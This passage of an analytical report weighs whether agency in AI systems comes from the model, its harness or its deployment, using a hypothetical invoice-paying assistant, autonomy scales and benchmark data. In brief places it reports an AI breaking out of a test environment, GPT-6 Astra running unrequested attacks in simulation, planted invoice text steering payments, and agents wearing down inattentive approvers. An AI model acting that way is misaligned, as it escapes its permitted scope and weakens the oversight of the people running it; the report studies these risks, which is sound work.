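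Counting only actions that take effect outside the model works better. No word of A's draft has any effect until the clerk sends the letter, so A takes no step of its own between words. In C, the harness runs a tool, which changes something or returns a result, and the model continues from there. By the same rule, B's three fields and the payment count as one step.

This reply holds, but it now depends heavily on what counts as "outside". *A Capability Framework* includes text outputs among an agent's actions, alongside tool calls and messages, so by its definition a draft is already an action. Whether text counts as an action depends on what receives it, as with B's three fields. A supporter of the behavioural view therefore has to drop the claim that feedback alone makes a system agentic, and also require a connection to something the system can affect. With that requirement, the definition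 explains why the same model can be part of an agentic system in one installation and not in another.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy and colleagues also point out that a reader may misjudge what a piece of text does for the model, which affects how to run the test. They imagine a function that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and so on) but adds ten to each number it writes down and subtracts ten when it reads the number back. Its record shows 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, yet it still gets the right answer. They also cite studies in which models disregarded details of their own reasoning text or left out factors that had affected the answer. A clerk who reads E's notes therefore cannot be sure which of them matter. Changing the notes and repeating the run gives better evidence, though one edit that makes no difference does not prove that the other notes don't matter.

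### Thermostats, Kubernetes and policy generation

A thermostat passes the test, and so does a controller in Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, but neither is what people usually mean by agentic AI. A thermostat turns on the heating, and the warmer room then makes it turn the heating off. If someone falsifies the temperature reading, the thermostat's next action changes without a person deciding anything. *Controllers*, part of the Kubernetes documentation, uses a thermostat to explain the system's own control loops, in which a controller compares the current state with a desired state and acts to bring them closer. If a controller should keep three copies of a program running and one crashes, it starts another. If a tester then changed the recorded number of running copies from three to two, the controller would start an unnecessary fourth copy.

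Franklin and Graesser, who accepted the thermostat as an agent, conceded that the resulting class was too large to be useful without further requirements.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, would exclude it by requiring an agent to generate policies, not just execute them. A policy is a mapping from observations to actions. A Kubernetes operator, a kind of controller, executes a policy that a developer wrote before deployment. It may run unattended for months, but it only applies known corrections to known kinds of mismatch. An agent built on a large language model receives a goal in ordinary language and works out a course of action that did not exist beforehand. Foster's definition of an agent has four parts: a goal, a policy generator, memory that persists across interactions, and an interface to an environment.

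Foster anticipates the objection that automated planners have generated behaviour for decades. Remote Agent, a program that controlled a spacecraft about 25 years ago, made plans in response to goals and changing conditions. He answers that engineers had to give such a planner an explicit model of the possible states, the available actions and their effects, which it then searched. A language-model agent often has to work out, while acting, what a tool will do and whether the result can be reversed. He treats the difference as a continuum from fixed procedures through parameterised policies and planners to open-ended generators.

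A more serious difficulty, which Foster partly raises himself, is that a trained model is also a fixed function when it runs. In the equation aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ), π is as settled before deployment for configuration C as it is for a Kubernetes operator. Foster's distinction therefore rests on whether the designers had to describe the task and list the relevant behaviours, not on whether the mapping exists in advance. This is partly a fact about the designers' knowledge, but it has practical consequences. Engineers can inspect an operator's policy before they install it, but with C they can only examine the generator, and Foster doubts that anyone could check every policy it might produce. He recommends enforcing the important limits in a small trusted mechanism outside the generator. For the invoice assistant, that could be a cap on payments in code that the model cannot change.

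An older proposal offers a way to check for policy generation by experiment. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, roughly count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one, and the floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Its chance of getting the cheese if it heads right is

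0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse is aware of this, the two figures swap and the mouse should change direction.

The self-generated-state test changes a piece of information, whereas Kenton and colleagues change the rule that connects actions to results. Under their test, a thermostat is not an agent, because if an engineer swaps the heater for a cooler, an existing thermostat still switches it on in a cold room. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), where the training process adapts but the finished policy usually does not.

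A language model's weights are frozen too, but its instructions can change. A tester could tell C that the payment tool now creates only a draft and that a second tool releases the money. C may well adjust its sequence of calls, whereas a Kubernetes operator would need new code. This test extends Kenton and colleagues' idea to a case they did not have in mind, but a company can at least try it.

Foster's answer excludes the thermostat and the operator, but it probably excludes configuration E as well. E has the memory Foster asks for, but its code does the same two things every night. C has the policy generator, but its memory lasts for only one invoice, so whether it meets his definition depends on whether an "interaction" is a tool call or a whole task. E's notes make its exclusion less certain. In them, the model could write that a certain supplier's account number should come from the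 cover letter, not the invoice. That rule would govern later payments, though no one at the company wrote it. This puts E a little way along Foster's continuum, but nowhere near the far end.

A supporter of the behavioural view must therefore either count the thermostat as agentic along with E, or require policy generation and lose half of the evidence that the component and the property are separate. Foster's requirement is closer to how people commonly use the term "agentic AI". The broader test is more useful for finding places where a past error can affect a future payment, provided the tester also records what kind of state is involved. A thermostat's state is a number, which can be wrong but cannot contain an instruction, whereas E's notes are free text that a model reads, so they can contain one.

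### The objection from chatbots

A chatbot receives its own earlier replies every time the user sends a message. If someone edits those replies, the next one will often change. By the first two steps of the test, an ordinary conversation contains self-generated state.

The usual reason for not calling a chatbot agentic is that a person supplies each new turn, so nothing happens in the loop without that person. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* instead excludes basic chatbots because they have no lasting and measurable effect on their environment. Both reasons hold for a chatbot that only produces text, because the user reads each reply, decides what to do about it, and can end the conversation.

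They work less well once the chatbot has tools. Suppose a clerk asks it to find a supplier's bank account, and it replies with a number that has two digits swapped. The clerk types "pay it". He has supplied the turn and decided that a payment should happen, but the destination comes from the model's earlier reply. If a tester changes the number in that reply, the money goes somewhere else. The clerk has decided on the destination only if he checked the number. Similarly, a user who types "continue" after every step keeps the conversation going without deciding anything about the next action.

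So the reply holds only if "a person deciding" means deciding on the particular thing that the state can change. This means the test no longer gives one answer for a whole product. The same chatbot can fail the test when the clerk dictates the account number and pass it a minute later when he relies on a number from the chatbot's own reply. For each action that matters to it, such as choosing an account or releasing a payment, a company would have to find out what the person at the keyboard sees and checks before it happens.

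## The view that autonomy is a matter of degree fixed by the whole deployment

A chatbot that relies on its own earlier reply for one payment and not for the next is hard to classify as either autonomous or not. Several accounts therefore treat autonomy as a matter of degree. In most of them, the degree depends on the whole deployment, meaning the model together with its harness, its permissions and the people who use it.

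### From a line to a scale

Engineers graded machines by degree of autonomy long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. A more familiar example is SAE J3016, the standard for driving automation, which has six levels, starting with one where a human does all the driving.

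In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Chan and colleagues urged researchers to anticipate the harms of such systems before companies deployed them widely. The word "increasingly" already implies a degree. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), a white paper from OpenAI, gave the property a name, "agenticness". They saw no clear line between agents and a system like GPT-4, and split agenticness into four components:

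- goal complexity, or how hard the goals would be for a human and how wide a range of them the system can achieve;
- environmental complexity, which grows with the number of tools, parties and fields involved and with the length of the task;
- adaptability to unexpected circumstances;
- independent execution, or how reliably the system achieves its goals with little human intervention or supervision.

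Only independent execution directly concerns supervision. A better model could therefore raise the invoice assistant's agenticness without changing the clerk's job at all.

Shavit and colleagues describe a failure that several parties could have prevented, not only the model's developer. A user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company that deployed it could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have made the purchases himself. Even the airline could have required a human's consent.

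Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as one of four dimensions, alongside efficacy (roughly, how much the system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. A system at the lowest grade can act only as directed by its principal, the person or group it acts for. They give each system an "agentic profile" rather than a total across the four dimensions, and draw profiles for the Go program AlphaGo, a Waymo driverless car, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 with tools. They argue that without such gradations, regulators could hold a fixed workflow and an independent agent to the same standard, which would be too strict for one or too loose for the other.

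### What each scale measures

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user:

1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads, but asks for the user's expertise and preferences.
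4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs sign-off for a consequential action.
5. Observer: the user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but nothing else.

Feng and colleagues work through all five levels with the same model, tools and computer, and the same request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 2, the user edits the agent's plan and does the data analysis himself. At level 4, the agent chooses the datasets and interrupts him mainly for items such as passwords and access keys. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. In their scheme, the user can also be another AI agent, so the orchestrator could be the approver for the payer in configuration F.

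The OECD's scale applies to a single action. According to PPC Land, a system has no action autonomy if it only recommends, low autonomy if it acts after a person approves, medium autonomy if it acts unless a person stops it, and high autonomy if no person is involved.

Other scales grade the program. In the guide to its agent-building library, smolagents, the AI model and software host Hugging Face sets levels by how far the model's output steers the program, from a "simple processor" to a "multi-step agent". The chipmaker NVIDIA has a similar scale for security work. In its *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, level 0 is a single call to a model and level 1 is several calls in a fixed order. At level 2, the model can choose between routes at fixed decision points. At level 3, it can freely decide which tools to use and when to stop, so the program contains a loop.

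The loop makes a great difference to anyone who has to trace where an attacker's text could go. If a level 2 system has three decision points with two options each, there are at most 2³ = 8 routes, and an engineer can check them all. A level 3 system that picks one of four tools at every step has

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

possible sequences after ten steps, and may not stop at ten. NVIDIA's scale is therefore a measure of predictability. A person watching the system doesn't lower its level.

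The same word can mean opposite things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng's levels with those Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, which describe the AI's role. At Morris's "consultant" level, the AI contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas at Feng's, the user is the consultant and the agent leads the work. A buyer who is promised a "consultant-level" agent therefore can't tell who leads the work without knowing which scale the vendor is using.

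### Autonomy, agency and the ISO definition

The OECD distinguishes autonomy, the capacity to act without direct human involvement, from agency. According to PPC Land's account of the OECD paper, agency is the capacity to set goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt strategically.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy, but they draw the boundary elsewhere. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, using "intention" loosely for whatever prompts an action. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. Suppose the company gives configuration C a new tool for editing supplier records. C's agency goes up on Feng's definition because it can do more, so their term partly covers what a security engineer would call authority. Its agency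 stays the same on the OECD's definition, because the tool does not make C better at formulating goals.

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, defines autonomy far more strictly, as the ability of a system to change its own goal or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that merely runs without human intervention under specified conditions is automated. By this standard C is not autonomous, however long it runs, because the company assigned it to settle invoices and C cannot change that. ISO's "autonomy" is closer to the OECD's "agency" than to the OECD's "autonomy". Few current products would meet ISO's definition, and Shavit and colleagues say they are generally referring to systems that pursue goals defined by humans.

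*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, which uses "autonomy" in another strict sense. A system lacks autonomy in this sense to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. Adding a clerk to C would not change C's autonomy in this sense, because the clerk changes neither what the designers built in nor what the system learns.

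In the ordinary sense of acting without a person deciding, autonomy depends almost by definition on the people around the system. In Russell and Norvig's sense, it could belong largely to the component. Anyone who claims that autonomy is a property of the deployment therefore has to say which sense they mean. The field evidence below concerns only the ordinary sense.

### Grading configurations C and D

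The only difference between C and D is that a clerk approves D's tool calls. Suppose that C's staff can read the logs and switch the assistant off, but have no other part in its work.

| Scale | What it grades | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The role left to the user | Level 5 | Level 4, with a feature of level 1 |
| OECD, as given by PPC Land | Whether a person approves or can stop an action | High | Low |
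| NVIDIA | How freely the model steers the program | Level 3 | Level 3 |

Two of the three grades change even though the model is the same. NVIDIA's does not, because NVIDIA treats manual approval as a safeguard to add to a level 3 system, not as something that lowers its level. But NVIDIA's grade also depends on more than the model, since the same model would be at level 0 in configuration B, where it gets one call.

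D is hard to place on Feng's scale because the scale combines who plans with who approves. In D the model does all the planning, which fits level 4, but at level 4 the user approves only consequential actions. D's rule that nothing runs without approval fits level 1, where the user is also in charge of the plan.

Another kind of scale assigns levels to types of AI. Schneider (2025), in *Generative to Agentic AI*, puts classical machine learning at level 0, generative AI at level 1 and three forms of agentic AI at levels 2 to 4. D seems to fit level 2, an "agent-oriented workflow" with human oversight, while C fits level 4, "autonomous decision-making". The only difference between them is that the company has given a clerk a task in D, but a reader could easily conclude from the levels that C and D contain different technology.

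### How people use the autonomy they have

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the strongest field evidence for the deployment view. It covers Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and nearly a million tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's public interface. Anthropic calls autonomy "an emergent characteristic of a deployment" that the model's behaviour, the user's oversight and the product's design shape.

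One measure is how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. At the 99.9th percentile, this time grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. It rose smoothly, without the jumps one would expect after each new model if capability alone were responsible. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed, but it could not measure these separately. The trend concerns only about one turn in a thousand. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and hardly changed, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

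Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but the data also fit a less comforting reading. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often, and they still interrupt only 9% of turns. Many interruptions had little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Claude Code required manual approval by default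 at the time, so some of the change may also be people finding the setting they wanted. Those who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

A newer study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives better evidence that how much an agent does on its own depends partly on the user. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A prompt from an expert in the task set off about 12 actions, while a novice's set off about five. The relationship with expertise remained when Anthropic controlled for the model family, the kind of work, the value of the task and other factors. However, Claude rated the users' expertise, partly from how precisely they framed their instructions, so the measure isn't independent of what happened in the session.

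In the same sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Averaging the two would make the split look fairly even and hide the fact that Claude chose most of the commands.

A change to a product's default setting can change the level of autonomy for many people at once. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from 14 August 2026 new sessions on several subscription plans would start in a mode where an automated classifier, instead of the user, reviews each tool call. For anyone who had kept the old default, the OECD grade of a typical action would go up with no change to the model.

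### When approval is only nominal

The clerk in D is useful only if he stops bad requests. Manual approval does poorly in the figures Anthropic published to justify auto mode. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. This alone does not show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe and an attentive reviewer would have approved them too. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented, so they were clearly willing to refuse in that format.

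In an experiment, researchers know which requests are bad. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

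If a clerk in D faced 80 wrong payment requests and performed like the average tester, he would stop about 11 and let 69 through. At the rate for long sessions, he would stop four. A real clerk might do better because he is responsible for the company's money, while the testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly. Given the study's results, the existence of an approval step is weak evidence that anyone is checking, but a company can't copy the study's catch rate into its own risk assessment.

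Feng and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. They ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4, and how to stop a misaligned agent from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They also point out that a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself carries similar risks to a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to do so.

People who grade autonomy disagree about this problem. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent is *designed* to operate without its user, so D keeps its level even when the clerk falls asleep. Anthropic describes autonomy as it occurs in practice, so D gradually moves towards C over an afternoon. An agent's level is easier to certify under Feng's definition. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate. The developer would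 have to renew the certificate if the tools, the model or the environment changed. But a clerk's attention can fail without any such change, so a company that relied on the certificate would also need to test the clerk, for example by slipping false requests in among the real ones.

Anthropic answers that regulators should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively, rather than require a person to approve every action. This works well for code, which, as Anthropic acknowledges, engineers can test and review before release. It works less well for invoices, because a payment may go out before anyone notices it. The company paying the invoices could hold all payments until the evening and let a clerk cancel any of them. On the OECD's scale, that raises D from low to medium autonomy, yet one careful review of the list might catch more problems than hundreds of separate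 approval prompts.

### What a single level can hide

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts Feng's levels and requires stricter controls at higher levels. NVIDIA rejects the assumption that a higher level is inherently riskier. In its experience, most of the risk comes from the tools, and a fully autonomous system with no sensitive tools can be fairly safe if its output is validated before use.

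Anthropic's data from customers' agents support NVIDIA on this. Claude scored groups of tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine system health checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores are only rough comparisons, and Anthropic often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Even so, they show that a defender who protected the most autonomous systems first would start with the wrong ones.

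NVIDIA's levels have a similar weakness at level 0, the safest class. NVIDIA recommends standard interface security for this level, reasoning that the system does nothing further with the model's output. B appears to be at level 0 because it has only one model call, but its code pays whatever account the model extracts.

Supporters of scales can reply that these objections apply only to using a single number. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles keep the dimensions separate, and NVIDIA tells engineers to assess the tools separately from the level. This is a good reply, but it gives up much of what made levels attractive, because a company can't just tell an insurer or a regulator that its assistant is "level 3" and expect them to know what to do.

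Osmond and Jego object to the scale itself. They hold that the execution loop makes an agent with live tools different in kind from a chatbot, while a scale based on human presence treats the two as though they differed only in supervision.

Osmond and Jego are right that removing the clerk from A would not produce C, because somebody would also have to build the loop. But C and D both have the loop, and the difference between them still matters to anyone with money at stake. Osmond and Jego describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the function call. A company can require that step for every payment, for payments above €1,000 or for none, so autonomy in this sense is already a matter of degree. Their point about the loop also fits NVIDIA's scale, where the loop separates level 3 from the levels below it.

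A harder problem is how to measure a level without measuring something else. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it falls short of a required success rate T, a user gives it more help in each new round until it succeeds. If S(ℓ) is its success rate with the help typical of level ℓ, its grade is

L = the highest ℓ for which S(ℓ) ≥ T

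The test works as intended for D, because nothing runs until somebody approves it. But if the company put a weaker model into C, the assistant might fail without help and receive a lower grade, even though it can still pay suppliers unsupervised in the real deployment. The test would then measure how much help the agent needs rather than how much supervision it gets, although Feng and colleagues had set out to separate autonomy from capability.

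The model's tendencies can also affect the level of autonomy. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, though it cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments. Replacing the model in C with one that never asked would reduce human involvement even if the tools, permissions and staff stayed the same.

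## The view that agency is trained into the model

If a company can reduce human involvement in configuration C just by installing a model that never asks questions, then some of the assistant's autonomy comes from the model. A stronger view is that most of it does. On this view, training builds planning, persistence and goal pursuit into the model's weights (the numbers inside f), and even a minimal harness is enough to produce this behavior. A defender who accepts this should examine the model first, because its tendencies will be present in every installation.

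### What training on long tasks changes

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models learn in this way to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

When the tasks involve tools, one attempt can contain dozens of model calls. In the simplest version of the method, the training program changes the weights θ after each attempt in proportion to

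R · Σₜ ∇θ log P(yₜ | xₜ; θ)

Here xₜ is the input that the harness builds at step t, yₜ is the model's output, and R is the score for the whole attempt. The gradient ∇θ gives the direction to move the weights to make yₜ more likely. Because R multiplies every term, a high score reinforces every output in the attempt, including a search at step 3 that only proved useful at step 40. The model can therefore learn, for example, to check a result or try another approach after a failure, even though no programmer wrote those behaviors into the harness.

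Suppose C looks up an order and the tool returns an error. One model might give up, while another might search under the supplier's former name and then write to the supplier. The company's code is the same in both cases, so the difference in persistence comes from the model.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, claims that AIs tend to become more driven and more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It also claims that engineers cannot get docile tools just by wanting them. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests.

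ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a less dramatic example, from tests of the model on unfamiliar puzzle games. In one setup, GPT-6 Astra could run code in a sandbox. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, added combat rules, modelled the guards' patrols and made a script to compare its predictions with what happened. An engineer might otherwise have built those parts into the harness. ARC Prize still treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

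OpenAI also gives priority to the model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls model alignment, which means training a model to do what people intend, the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour, and monitoring an additional layer. The system card offers some support for this. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 for an even chance of success, up from 18. The tests used OpenAI's own automated attacker, and a person who studies one company's assistant may do better.

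### Tool AI and agent AI

The debate over whether agency lies in a calculation or in how its result is used is older than these models. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work in "tool mode". In his explanation, which Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter. The tool then summarises the calculation for a user, whereas the agent executes the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes and displays the best one. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the two steps in most or all modern software, and so could choose either mode.

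In his view, the invoice assistant can do the same calculation in A and C, and its agency comes from what the company connects it to. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, disagrees for two reasons.

One reason is economic. If automation can speed up only a share p of a process, the whole process can become at most

1 / (1 − p)

times faster. If the clerk's approvals take up half the time in D, a better model can never make D more than twice as fast, so the company has a growing incentive to remove the clerk. Gwern also expects people who rely on a tool to lose the skill to check it. This explains why companies turn tools into agents, but the clerk is in the harness, so it does not show that agency is in the weights.

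Gwern's other reason is that choosing actions well also improves the calculation itself, because a system can choose which data to examine, how long to think and what to look up. He adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only communicating, so the best agent should at least match the best tool. This assumes that the agent can learn when not to act. If he is right, developers who want the best tool will train it like an agent, and Karnofsky's first step will no longer be a plain calculation. Gwern thought the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

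A tool's advice can also lead its users to use it as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan that uses its controller's resources. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to have it act directly. In configuration A, a draft could recommend giving the assistant access to the bank account.

In *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a discussion under Karnofsky's original post, one contributor suggested that a tool would tend to optimise its answer separately from how it presents that answer. Reinforcement learning can undo this separation. If the reward function scores replies by user approval, training reinforces making bad answers look good as well as finding good ones.

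Yet Gwern also weakens the case for locating agency in the model alone, because he denies that there is a hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment. Google Maps only displays routes, but countless drivers follow them and change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. The route calculation would not have this effect without the drivers.

The most developed recent proposal for a tool-like system is "Scientist AI", from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty. The system would be designed to explain the world rather than act in it or please people. It could help with research, and it could also serve as a guardrail that blocks another system's action if the estimated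 probability of harm is too high. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop the idea. Commercial developers have meanwhile continued to train models to carry out long tasks with tools.

Bengio's proposal makes most sense if training affects agency. If agency came only from deployment, he could put any existing model in configuration A. But non-agentic training alone would not be sufficient. A company could ask a Scientist AI which payment is most likely to settle an invoice and have code make that payment without anyone's approval, even though the model has no goal of its own.

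### Harm that depends on what the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) is the best-known case against looking for safety in the model. Their main example is a phishing email, which may contain only a reminder of a deadline and a request to open a link. The harmful content is on the linked page, which is not in the model's input. A model could be sure of refusing to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious addresses.

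They see few exceptions. One is sexual material involving children, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented.

The forged invoice fits their argument well because the model's input does not show who owns the account. Training cannot supply that fact, but checking the account against the supplier's verified bank details can.

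Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its context, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor are less absolute than their title. They write mainly about misuse, and say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection and that aligning models is not useless.

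Agents have changed the argument somewhat since 2024. A model that builds both the phishing email and the fake login page can infer what the email is for, and C can look up an order that a chatbot could not access. A model with tools may therefore have enough context to refuse. However, an attacker can still request the email in one session and the page in another.

Snover, in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, takes the system view further. He argues that if engineers build an image classifier that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", it doesn't matter how intelligent the model inside is. This is convincing for the classifier because neither label can do any harm. B's output is also restricted, to three fields, but one of them can contain any account number, so the restriction doesn't provide the same protection.

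Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is compatible with the claim that training puts planning and persistence into a model's weights. They are asking what makes an output harmful, and the same persistent, well-trained planner can do harm in one company and useful work in another.

### The same harness with different models

If agency is trained into the model, a new model in an unchanged harness should behave differently. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a good test of this. A system gets no instructions and has to explore each game, infer the goal and plan its moves. Its score depends on how efficiently it acts compared with people. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same interface and lets the model choose what notes to keep.

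OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives official scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. Changing the model while keeping the same harness can therefore raise the score from near zero to more than 60%. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on long tasks, because the models may also differ in size, data and many other ways.

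These scores measure capability, or what a system can do. Models also differ in propensity, or how often they do something when they have the opportunity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often OpenAI's models completed out-of-scope attacks that nobody had requested in simulation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI cautions that a model may behave differently if it detects a simulation.

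This result is harder to explain with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument than phishing is, because no user was hiding a malicious purpose and the model had information about what was in scope. Defenders have good reason to want to know such rates before choosing a model.

However, the rates mix capability with propensity, because a model that cannot complete an attack will score zero even if it often tries. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a separate AISI test from December 2026 in which GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Some of the gap between 29.2% and 6.3% may therefore reflect Astra's greater skill. AISI notes that better scaffolding, the software around the model, could improve the results, so Sol's failures do not prove that its weights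 lack the ability.

### The same model with different harnesses

On the day GPT-6 Astra was released, ARC Prize also published the model's scores with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. With this harness, the best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
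|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers, changes the Standard score by up to 45 points but the Adapter score by only about three. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher in the Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

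OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced this cut-off with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Lost reasoning might also explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. With no reasoning effort, Astra may have put more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness kept.

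The choice of harness can easily distort a comparison between models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the two scores without that caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that its product raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it holds up, the gap between Opus 5 and Astra on this benchmark depends almost entirely on the harness.

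A supporter of the trained-in view can accept nearly all of this. The Provider Adapter only preserves the model's own reasoning and contains no strategy for the games. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness tests them in conditions they weren't trained for. Extra machinery also doesn't always help. ARC Prize (2026) found that one winning entry in an ARC-AGI-3 competition scored best with all its additional machinery turned off.

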